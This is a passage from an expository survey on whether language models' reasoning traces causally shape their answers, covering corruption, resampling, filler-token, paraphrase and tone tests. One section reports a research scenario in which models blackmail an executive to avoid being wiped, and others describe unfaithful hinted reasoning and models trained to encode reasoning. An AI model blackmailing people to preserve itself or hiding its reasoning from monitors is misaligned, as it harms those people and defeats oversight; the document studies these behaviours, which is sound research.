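The main objection to corruption tests is that the model may copy its answer from the trace. Many traces end with a sentence that states the conclusion, such as "The answer is 24." If a test alters that sentence, the answer may change because the model copies the altered conclusion, whether or not it uses the reasoning above.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia divided worked solutions to school mathematics problems into thirds, corrupted one third at a time, and had a model answer from the edited text without adding to it. Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, got 97% right with the intact solutions. Corrupting the first or middle third made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third cut accuracy to 21%. Taken at face value, this suggests that the important reasoning happens near the end.

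Garcia then replaced only the verdict line with a sentence containing no number and repeated the test. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, so the drop shrank from 76 points to 4, or about 19-fold. (The 76-point figure seems to come from 100 problems and the 4-point figure from 300, so the exact ratio is less certain than the large decrease.) In a model with 14 billion parameters, the drop shrank from 17 points to 2.

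A further experiment varied the reasoning and the verdict line separately. The 3-billion model's accuracy was:

| | Correct verdict line | Wrong verdict line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The verdict line had a much larger effect than the reasoning, but correct reasoning still raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the verdict line was wrong. Garcia's early-answering results suggest that reasoning may also help a model reach a conclusion, even if the model mostly takes its answer from the verdict line when given the finished text.

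Small models often followed a wrong verdict line after correct reasoning, but a larger one almost never did. The rate was 63% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 100% in Qwen 2.5-7B, 30% in Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, and 1% in Qwen 2.5-32B. The wrong line was more emphatic in the prompts for the 3-billion and 7-billion models, but even with the plainer wording, the 7-billion model followed it 59% of the time. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading above the question, the 7-billion model followed it in only 2% of cases. The effect also occurred when the answers were words instead of numbers, at a rate of 76% on 150 commonsense questions.

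This objection is weaker against Lanham and colleagues' test, in which the model writes a new verdict line after the mistake, than against single-step deletion. In the television example, the mistake changed the calculation, and the trace then named a new option before the model gave its answer. Even if the model copied that option, the mistake had still influenced the answer through the trace. In their single-step deletion test, Basu and Chakraborty report dropping only sentences shorter than 15 characters, so a longer verdict line would apparently have stayed in place while they deleted the other steps one by one. If the model copied that line, measured step necessity would be almost zero, however much the reasoning had contributed to the verdict.

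### Three controls

Garcia proposes three controls for any corruption test:

- Ask the question without a trace. If the model does just as well, it may be ignoring the trace, and the test can't show which steps matter.
- Record where each trace states its answer. If the verdict always comes at the end, a strong effect there may only reflect copying.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, because a test at one position can't distinguish reliance on reasoning from reliance on a verdict that happens to be there.

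He also recommends repeating the whole test with the verdict line replaced by neutral text, and checking whether the same part of the trace still matters most. The neutral text needs checking too, because one of his replacements, a statement that the model would verify the calculation, led Qwen 2.5-7B to put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers.

In an advice trace, the verdict may appear several times. The assistant might write "a trial period looks sensible" after the paragraph on savings and again after the one on the friendship. The auditor would have to remove all of these sentences, since the model could copy the verdict from any that remained.

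### Following reasons or copying a conclusion

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a model that takes camera images from an underground car park, writes a reasoning trace, and gives a driving command such as "turn right". With its own traces, the model scored 72.14 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy (the F1 score). When the researchers replaced each trace with a fixed one that did not match the scene, the score fell to 11.84.

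An unrelated trace might simply have confused the model. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they kept the model's own description of the scene but randomly inverted the words for directions. This produced a plausible trace with the wrong conclusion, and the score fell to 16.80. They infer that the model follows the conclusion of the reasoning rather than superficial features of the wording.

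The result shows that the command depends on the trace, but not that it depends on the reasons in the trace. The sample traces describe the signs, analyse the junction, and then end with a line such as "the navigation decision is to turn right". Inverting the directions would apparently invert this line too, so the score would fall by the same amount if the model only copied the line.

The model also scored slightly higher, 73.49, when trained and run without traces. As with Cox and colleagues' misleading traces, the text could overturn a decision that the model could make without it. The inverted traces strongly affected the spoken-style command but had little effect on a related task, in which the model plotted a path to a target. There, they increased the average error only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres.

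Lin and colleagues also trained the model on shorter traces, and their sample of these has no decision line. Inverting the directions in such traces would better test whether the model follows the reasons, because it would have to work out a command from the signs and the junction by itself.

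## Why do hand-written edits and resampled edits give different results?

When an auditor changes "eight months" to "eighteen months" in the assistant's trace, or adds a doubt of her own, the trace contains text that the assistant might never have written. If the advice stays the same, she can't tell whether this kind of deliberation has no influence or whether her edit imitated it poorly.

A trace is also only one of many that the model could have written. The software picks each token partly at random, so the same question can lead to different traces, some more probable than others. Resampling takes its alternatives from the model itself. The researcher keeps the trace up to a chosen sentence, has the model write the rest again many times, and counts how often each answer comes up.

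### Resampling from a chosen sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find the sentences that matter most in a reasoning trace. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time. (If a model always gives the same answer, resampling can't show what the answer depends on.) For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

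One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell as the model continued with this first approach, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when the model switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary.

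Early answering misses the importance of sentence 13, where the model decides on a calculation. If the model has to answer right after that sentence, it hasn't done the calculation yet, so its answer is still wrong. Across all 20 traces, early answering made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more importance to plans and to sentences where the model reconsidered. Once the model has chosen a method, it usually does the same calculation even when that step is resampled.

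To measure a sentence's counterfactual importance, Bogdan and colleagues compare two sets of answers. Write *S* for the original sentence and *T* for the sentence that the model writes in its place:

importance(*S*) = KL[ *p*(answer | *T*, where *T* differs in meaning from *S*) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*) ]

The condition on *T* is there because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again, and such a replacement doesn't show what happens without the original. Software compares the sentences' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and keeps only replacements sufficiently unlike the original.

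KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible answer, take the logarithm of its probability without the sentence divided by its probability with it. Then average these logarithms, weighting each by the answer's probability without the sentence. Suppose a model choosing between yes and no says yes 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it:

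0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference, and it has no upper limit. It doesn't show which answer the sentence favours.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing one sentence may not remove its idea, because the model can make the same point again later. *Thought Anchors* leaves this problem open. The problem may be common, since *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing a step, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler had very similar effects on the outcome. The paper suggests this is because the model can recover the answer from other steps.

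*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called resilience to track how persistently a removed idea returns. After the model has rewritten the trace from the chosen sentence onwards, software looks for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the model rewrites the trace again from the matching sentence. The original sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its idea survives before a rewrite leaves it out.

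They also define a stricter version of counterfactual importance, counterfactual++, which uses the same formula but counts only continuations in which the idea never returns. This distinguishes a point that has no influence from one that the model makes again.

The stricter measure still leaves in place any mention of the idea before the chosen sentence or in the user's message. It also doesn't account for redundant reasons, since a different reason in the trace may support the same conclusion.

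### Motives and plans in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues tested these measures on a decision. In their scenario, an AI system called Alex manages email for a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A language model then judged what Alex did in each continuation, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

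Statements of self-preservation seem to have little effect on whether the model blackmails Johnson, although sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" make it natural to read these traces as showing that it does so to save itself. In all four models, these statements had the lowest resilience of any type of sentence, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 would mean a shift from 50% to about 53%, too small to detect reliably with 100 samples. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more, whereas on the ordinary measure all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

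Plans score high partly because of how the measure works. A typical planning sentence proposes emailing Johnson to threaten him with exposure. If the researchers discard every continuation in which a similar plan returns, they also discard most of those that end in blackmail, so the outcome is bound to change. Such a sentence comes close to stating the verdict, and its high score does not show that the model weighed anything before writing it.

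The result for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can drop a statement about self-preservation and still blackmail someone. It suggests that these statements did little to produce the decision. It doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because the prompt still includes the shutdown and an instruction to consider what the model's situation means for its goals, and earlier statements about survival may remain in the trace. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that a test of the text can't settle what happens inside the model.

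### Inserting a doubt

Another experiment by Macar and colleagues gives the most direct comparison between hand-written and resampled edits. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. They tried to discourage blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, introduced a pause or questioned the approach.

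The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model write possible next sentences and used embeddings to select those with the intended meaning. They inserted the sentences at the five most important positions in each trace.

Off-policy insertions mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled insertions had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions, so it doesn't depend on picking the most important ones.

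In one blackmail trace, the model noted that only Johnson could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model then quoted the email that supported this claim. In another trace, the model speculated that Johnson's lover might have his passcode. In a resampled sentence, it called this idea speculative, then turned to writing to the board about the risks of the shutdown.

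The model's continuation depends only on the preceding text, so a hand-written sentence would have the same effect as an identical resampled one. The difference must therefore come from which sentences each method supplies. In these examples, the resampled doubt responds to a particular weak point in the reasoning, while the hand-written one could appear anywhere in it. This relevance may explain part of resampling's advantage. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent compose sentences using the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. These sentences worked less well than resampled ones, so making the wording probable is apparently not enough.

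In conference slides for *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak effects of off-policy insertions to error correction: unfamiliar text triggers it, and the model ignores or overwrites the insertion. Their data suggest that overwriting is more common. They compared the 128 characters before and after each insertion in the blackmail traces. Off-policy sentences had no effect on the next few words in 25 to 28% of cases, against 11% for resampled ones. But they changed the plan in 62 to 65% of cases, almost as often as resampled sentences did (67%), even though they hardly changed the final decision.

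Mathematics was an exception, with hand-written insertions changing the plan in 65% of cases and resampled ones in 55%, although the average change was slightly larger with resampling. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. This may be why planted mistakes, like those in Lanham and colleagues' algebra problems, often carry through to the answer. Advice seems closer to the blackmail decision, so an auditor who inserts a generic doubt and sees no change has learned little. However, the hand-written reasons that Hao and colleagues inserted did change models' lists of famous people, so hand-written text isn't always weak.

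### Does the model notice the edit?

A model could resist an edit because it recognises that someone has tampered with its text, or because the edit conflicts with a preference it already has. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations using harmless preference questions, such as whether independent games are better than blockbusters. They kept the questions on which a model consistently chose the same option, then inserted the start of some reasoning for the other option.

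Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In about half of these (25% of all cases), it answered afterwards that it had written the inserted text itself. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether models identified the text as foreign. Whether they went back to their usual answer depended mainly on whether the text opposed their preference. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from a stable leaning and not from spotting the edit. (Claude doesn't allow outsiders to write in its real reasoning trace, so the researchers used an imitation of one in the visible reply.)

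Open reasoning models seem poor at spotting edits to their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, which detected changes only slightly better than chance even after being warned that their traces might have been altered. They did no better on their own traces than on another model's. When told that a step had been inserted, deleted or paraphrased, they located an irrelevant insertion in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases, but deletions and paraphrases in less than 10%. An auditor should therefore avoid irrelevant insertions, but an edit that the model can't detect may still fail to change its answer.

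A model may also react to unfamiliar text without being able to report it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models trained as assistants were three to four times less uncertain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. The models had an internal signal that tracked how surprising the latest token was, and changing this signal changed their uncertainty. A sentence the model would not have written could therefore make what follows less predictable, although the study did not test whether this helps a model return to its original decision.

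### Small influences on a hiring decision

Resampling can also estimate the effect of each kind of remark on a decision. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They varied only the candidate's name, to suggest a Black or White woman or man, and chose eight résumés on which the model's decision varied. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated:

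effect of a remark = average of (chance of yes after the remark − chance of yes before it)

Unlike KL divergence, this shows the direction of the effect. Some of the results were:

| Remark | Change in the chance of an interview, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +7.5 on one résumé |
| "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets." | +3.6 on one résumé |
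| "So maybe he's too senior." | −2.7 on one résumé |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 on one résumé |
| "So maybe he's overqualified." | +1.0 to +1.3 on four résumés |

The first remark, or one very like it, raised the chance of an interview for all eight résumés, perhaps because it frames the decision as only whether to meet the candidate. The last row is puzzling because Macar and colleagues list overqualification among the most common reasons for declining an interview. But the method compares each remark with what the model would otherwise probably have written at that point, so a tentative "maybe he's overqualified" might raise the chance of an interview if the alternative was a firmer objection.

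The same feature changes how much the verdict line appears to matter. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the decision was no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect. The earlier reasoning had settled the decision, so the model would have written the same verdict again if the line had been removed. Garcia found that small models often followed a wrong verdict line when he wrote one into the trace. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow whatever verdict it reads even if the verdict it writes itself comes from its earlier reasoning.

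The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender as a reason, but they still affected which remarks it made. Remarks it made more often about Black women than about White men tended to raise the chance of a yes, although the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in the remarks accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between the two groups. That figure is less reliable, because the regression didn't use resampling and can't distinguish remarks that changed the decision from remarks that merely accompanied it.

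### Moving a biased trace to an unbiased question

The same researchers used a transplant to track how a hint influences a trace that never mentions it. They gave the 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of that answer by more than ten percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the trace's first sentence under the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

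As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the trace into a prompt with no hint, the model chose the hinted answer more often, usually with no sudden jump. The increase therefore had to come from the trace. They call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly changes many choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider, and no single sentence is a lie. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

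The gradual rise is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any trace makes its own conclusion more likely as the model reads more of it. An independent follow-up on a personal blog, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, tested this with two smaller models after removing duplicates from the original questions. Complete hinted traces raised the hinted answer from about 30% to 93% in one model and 77% in the other. Correct traces, written without a hint, raised the correct answer by similar amounts, to 91% and 84%.

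The experiment therefore shows that a hint can influence the answer through the trace even when the trace doesn't mention the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis also suggested. The missing second thoughts are stronger evidence than the shape of the curve that the hint works through many small changes.

### What resampling costs

Resampling needs far more computation than a single edit. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so resampling 100 times from every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per trace. If the continuations averaged half the length of the trace, the model would write about 30 million tokens to analyse one answer. The résumé study resampled only once per sentence but needed 16,000 traces to compensate. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs,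 and suggest saving computation by resampling mainly at positions likely to matter.

The researcher also has to be able to read the raw trace and restart the model from inside it. Napa and colleagues note that developers of proprietary frontier models do not allow this through their public interfaces. An outside auditor can use resampling on open models, but would need the developer's help to test many of the assistants that people ask for advice.

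Resampling can also test only what the model might write. If the nurse's message says eight months, the assistant may never write "eighteen" however often the auditor resamples, so the auditor would have to insert that mistake by hand. The automatic selection of sentences can also go wrong, because embeddings can place "her savings are enough" close to "her savings are not enough", which shares its topic and most of its words. The software might then discard a real reversal as a repetition, or accept a replacement that makes the opposite point. The auditor would need to read a sample of the selected sentences to see how often this happens.

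## Is it the content of the deliberation, its wording or its length that matters?

When an auditor deletes or resamples the paragraph about the nurse's savings, she changes what the trace says, how it is phrased, how long it is and how careful it sounds. If the advice then changes, any of these could be the reason. A trace might help a model in four ways:

- Content: the model uses the considerations and intermediate results in the trace, such as the point that eight months of savings would not cover a slow first year.
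- Exact wording: the model relies on details of phrasing or punctuation that carry information a human reader wouldn't notice.
- Extra computation: each additional token gives the model more room to calculate before it answers, whatever the token is.
- Tone: careful-sounding text leads the model to continue as a careful adviser would.

Lanham and colleagues tested the second and third explanations but mention tone only in a footnote.

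### Rewording the trace

In their paraphrase test, a language model reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. It wasn't given the question, so nothing prompted it to add reasoning that led to the right answer. The original model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. The researchers avoided rewording whole traces because the original model could then repeat the answer stated at the end.

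Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched accuracy with the original traces on almost all the question sets. If the trace had helped because of a hidden code in its wording, paraphrasing should have removed that benefit. The strongest evidence comes from AQuA, the algebra set, because the trace gave little or no benefit on the other seven sets. Accuracy could also have stayed the same if some answers changed from right to wrong and as many changed from wrong to right.

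The test doesn't have to rely on accuracy. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, measure the probability of whatever answer the model gave, so their version needs no correct answer. Write *p* for the probability of that answer after the original trace and *q* for its probability after the paraphrased one:

paraphrase score = (ln *q* − ln *p*) / −(ln *q* + ln *p*)

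A score of 0 means that the rewording made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as the original answer becomes impossible. The score can be misleading when the model starts out confident. A fall in the answer's probability from 90% to 50% gives about −0.74, but a fall from 99% to 90% gives −0.83, because the formula depends on the ratio of the two logarithms, not the size of the drop. An auditor should also look at the probabilities.

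To check that the test can detect reliance on wording, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its traces in a fixed code that substituted other words for numbers and key terms. As expected, paraphrasing the traces lowered the probability of the model's answers, although on one of the three tasks the effect faded as training continued. This result makes it more credible that the test would have detected a code in other models, but it comes from small models trained specifically to use one on three kinds of puzzle.

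Paraphrasing without changing the meaning is harder with advice than with calculations. Rewording a sentence doesn't change the value of 0.3 × 0.24, but "a thin cushion" and "a limited reserve" may count against the partnership to different degrees. If the advice changes, the paraphrase may therefore have altered the strength of a reason.

### How a model can calculate over dots

The filler-token test compares a model's answers after a row of dots with its immediate answers. If the dots help, it can't be because they contain information about the question.

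Dots can help because a model computes activations (long lists of numbers) at every position in the text, including the dots. It does this in a series of layers, and through attention each layer can use the activations at earlier positions. At a dot, the model can therefore compute something from the question and store the result in its activations, where later positions can use it.

Dots let a model do more calculations side by side, but not a longer sequence of them. When a model writes "0.072" in a trace, the number becomes new input, and the next calculation can use all the layers again. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer.

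Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, built a task to exploit this. The model receives a list of entries, each made of several digits, and has to say whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In a one-digit version, the list might be 3, 4, 8 and 9, and the answer is yes because 3 + 8 + 9 = 20. The model can calculate the sum of each of the six possible pairs at a different dot. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether the list contains a third number that would bring the total to a multiple of ten. At the answer position, it then only has to detect whether any of these checks succeeded.

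A small model trained from scratch reached 100% accuracy with filler dots but failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only if its training also included worked solutions that split the problem into independent pairs. Ordinary step-by-step solutions, in which later steps depend on earlier results, were not enough. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the assistants of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that nothing in their design ruled it out.

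### From no gain to large gains

The evidence from 2023 was consistent with that conclusion. Lanham and colleagues replaced each trace with filler tokens (dots), varying the number from zero to the length of the longest of 100 traces for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets. It fell slightly on some, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike anything in the model's training.

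Newer models sometimes do become more accurate with filler tokens, without special training. Ryan Greenblatt reported this for several commercial models in 2025. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his finding that 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked steps.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplication of four-digit numbers. They gave each model ten examples, inserted the numbers from 1 to 100 after the question, and made it answer immediately. Some of the accuracy figures were:

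| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
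| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Differences of two or three points could be due to chance, since each test used about 1,000 problems. The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, but this result is less reliable because outsiders can't insert text into that model's reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have influenced it.

Brauer and colleagues found that filler improved the accuracy of two large open models on questions that require an intermediate result. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72%. On short chains of equations, it improved from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek V3 gained only three points when a question required two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any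 of these tasks, which makes sense if the model uses the filler positions to work on what it has just read.

They also tested this more directly by taking two questions that added the same number to different facts and copying the model's stored activations at the filler positions from the first question to the second. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the first question. Most answers did not switch, but the correct answer to the first question generally became much more probable. The filler dots were identical in both questions, so the information must have been in the activations.

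### Why filler helps on some tasks and not others

The type of task probably explains part of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 results. The tasks with large gains have short questions and need a few intermediate results, which the model can calculate at the filler positions. Most of Lanham and colleagues' questions were multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading or common sense, so the model may have had little to calculate.

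The chains of equations are compatible with this, even though each step depends on the one before. They are short enough for DeepSeek V3 to sometimes solve them in a single pass, computing earlier steps in earlier layers. Brauer and colleagues found that filler spread this same process across more positions. The computation with filler looked more like the model's ordinary immediate answer than like a written derivation.

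Whether filler helps also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Qwen3-235B solved only 11% of the nested arithmetic problems without filler, and none of the 17 kinds of filler that Baherwani and colleagues tried raised that score. All 17 helped on an easier task, counting the variables in a piece of code. GPT-5.5 already solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems, which left almost no room for improvement.

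But task type can't be the whole explanation. On AQuA, Lanham and colleagues' model had a lot to calculate and plenty of room to improve, yet dots didn't help. Newer models are probably also better at using the extra positions. Neither of the 2026 studies tested its models on the 2023 tasks, which a direct comparison would require.

An improvement with filler doesn't prove that the model used the filler for extra computation, either. In one multiplication experiment, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from drawing on anything before them, including the question. The gain remained, so the model can't have been working on the question at those positions. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) offers another explanation. It reports that repeated punctuation in a prompt improves reasoning by shifting activations in the first layer, and that adjusting the activations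 directly gives a similar benefit without added text.

The choice of filler can also change how a model responds. Using lists of animals, fruits or colours as filler reduced Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 91% to nearly zero, apparently because the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers. An auditor who replaces the nurse's deliberation with dots may likewise change the style of the reply for reasons unrelated to the missing deliberation.

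None of these experiments asked a model to weigh competing considerations. An assistant could in principle assess the nurse's savings, her mother's care and the risk to the friendship at separate filler positions, then combine them when it answers. That a model can add two remembered numbers over a row of dots is weak evidence that it could also weigh considerations this way.

### The same reasoning in more words

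A test that changes a trace's length but keeps its content complements the use of filler, which removes the content and keeps the length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same mathematics questions and paired short traces with longer ones that followed the same plan and had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Because the models wrote both traces themselves, unfamiliar text can't explain the results.

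For 13 reasoning models from various developers, longer traces were 0.5 points less accurate on average, which is practically no difference. A group of five smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 1.9 points with longer traces. Some models without reasoning training also gained on easier problems, by 7.9 points in one case. Matching the plans was important because models write more when they are struggling, which would otherwise have made longer traces look harmful.

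Wang and Reid then had a language model label what the longer traces added, without telling it which traces had succeeded. Restating and elaborating were no more common in pairs where the longer trace did better than in pairs where it did worse. Checking a result was more common in pairs where the longer trace did better, both in the group with the 1.9-point gain and in the other reasoning models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that extra text helps when the model uses it to check a result.

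In a second experiment, Wang and Reid padded concise worked solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the effect of padding on accuracy ranged from a 2.5-point drop to a 4.9-point gain. Slightly longer, more detailed reasoning beat the padded version by 2 to 25 points. They conclude that padding recovers none of the benefit, which is a little too strong given the 4.9-point gain in one case, but padding was clearly a poor substitute for reasoning.

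These results are mostly about mathematics. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense, wordier reasoning lowered accuracy in two of four model families. Those questions are closer to advice than mathematics is, so longer deliberation may not improve advice, even if what it adds is relevant.

Training can also weaken the link between a trace's content and the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites several studies in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately. To validate a second test, Liu and colleagues trained such a model. The test replaces a trace with an equally long one from an unrelated task. If the answer's probability hardly changes, the content of the trace was not needed. The test identified the trained model, but it also adds an instruction to write irrelevant reasoning, so it changes the prompt as well as the trace.

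### Text that only sounds like reasoning

The tone explanation is that a trace works by prompting the model to imitate a more cautious or thoughtful writer. Lanham and colleagues did not pursue this explanation, and they say that Wei and colleagues had found evidence against it in 2022. But their list of the three explanations that Wei and colleagues tested does not include tone, so it is unclear how direct that evidence was.

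Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, although they were studying how models recover from bad reasoning. They collected stock phrases that reasoning models often use, such as "Hmm, let me think", and combined them by hand into 15 uninformative thoughts. A typical one contains a plan to break the problem down, a mention of some sub-questions, a claim to know their answers and an announcement of a conclusion, but no reference to the actual question and no answer.

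The researchers inserted these thoughts at the start of the reasoning in five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then let each model continue. Accuracy on mathematics, science and programming questions fell, but by less than it did after long thoughts about an unrelated question or thoughts that reached a wrong answer. When asked directly, most of the models could identify the uninformative thoughts as empty.

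So careful-sounding text made these models' answers somewhat worse. One likely reason is that the text includes a claim that the work is already done, which may make the model stop early. If so, the result is partly due to premature conclusions and not only to tone. The models could also continue reasoning after the inserted text, so the experiment can't show how well they would have answered from the tone alone. To find that out, a researcher would have to end the reasoning immediately after the inserted text and compare the answer with one given without any trace.

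Another result suggests that wording can help indirectly. Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted thoughts. This raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect thoughts and after full-length thoughts about a slightly altered question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Accuracy after the incorrect and altered-question thoughts was still at most about half its normal level. The phrase contains no information about the question, so it presumably helped by leading the model to write new reasoning. Instructing the model in the prompt to find and correct mistakes had almost no effect.

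*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) examines tone using a model's internal activations. One prompt asks the model to restate a mathematics problem with words such as "First" and "Therefore", but without calculating anything. The paper concludes that a feature it had linked to reasoning reflects the reasoning itself and not this kind of wording. This is weak evidence against the tone explanation, because the comparison measured the feature and not whether the answers improved.

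For advice, an uninformative thought is a closer control than dots or reasoning about an unrelated question, because it keeps the assistant's style without introducing another topic. Replacing the nurse's deliberation with dots removes the considerations, but also the careful tone and everything else that makes the text resemble the assistant's own writing. Reasoning about an unrelated question keeps the style but introduces a distraction. In 28 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues inspected after short irrelevant thoughts, the model had continued in the style of the wrong topic.

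Tone is also a more serious concern for advice than for mathematics, because a careful tone could favour the cautious option. After reading a page about the difficulty of the choice and the importance of not rushing, with no mention of savings, friendship or care, the assistant might still recommend a trial period, because a careful adviser would probably suggest that next. If replacing the deliberation with dots changed the advice but replacing it with this kind of placebo did not, the advice may have depended more on the careful tone than on any of the nurse's circumstances that the assistant had written about.

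## What counts as deliberation doing real causal work?

Suppose an auditor replaces the assistant's deliberation, and its advice to the nurse stays the same with a careful-sounding placebo but changes with a row of dots. The deliberation influenced the advice, but not in a way that should reassure the nurse. The auditor has to decide which kinds of influence count before she can say what the test has shown.

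### Three properties of a whole trace

Jia and colleagues define three properties that a faithful trace should have. Write *P* for the prompt (here, the nurse's message), *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer:

sufficiency: H(*A* | *C*) is low

completeness: I(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0

necessity: changing *C* changes *A*

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a reader who has seen only the deliberation thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant will recommend a trial period and a 10% chance that it will tell the nurse to decline:

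−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The entropy is 0 if the reader is certain and 1 bit if she thinks the two options are equally likely. A sufficient trace therefore lets a reader predict the advice.

I is conditional mutual information, the amount by which the reader's uncertainty falls when she sees the nurse's message as well. If it falls from 0.47 to 0.10 bits, the message holds 0.37 bits of information about the advice that the deliberation left out. With a complete trace, the message adds nothing. (Strictly, both quantities are averages over many questions and traces.)

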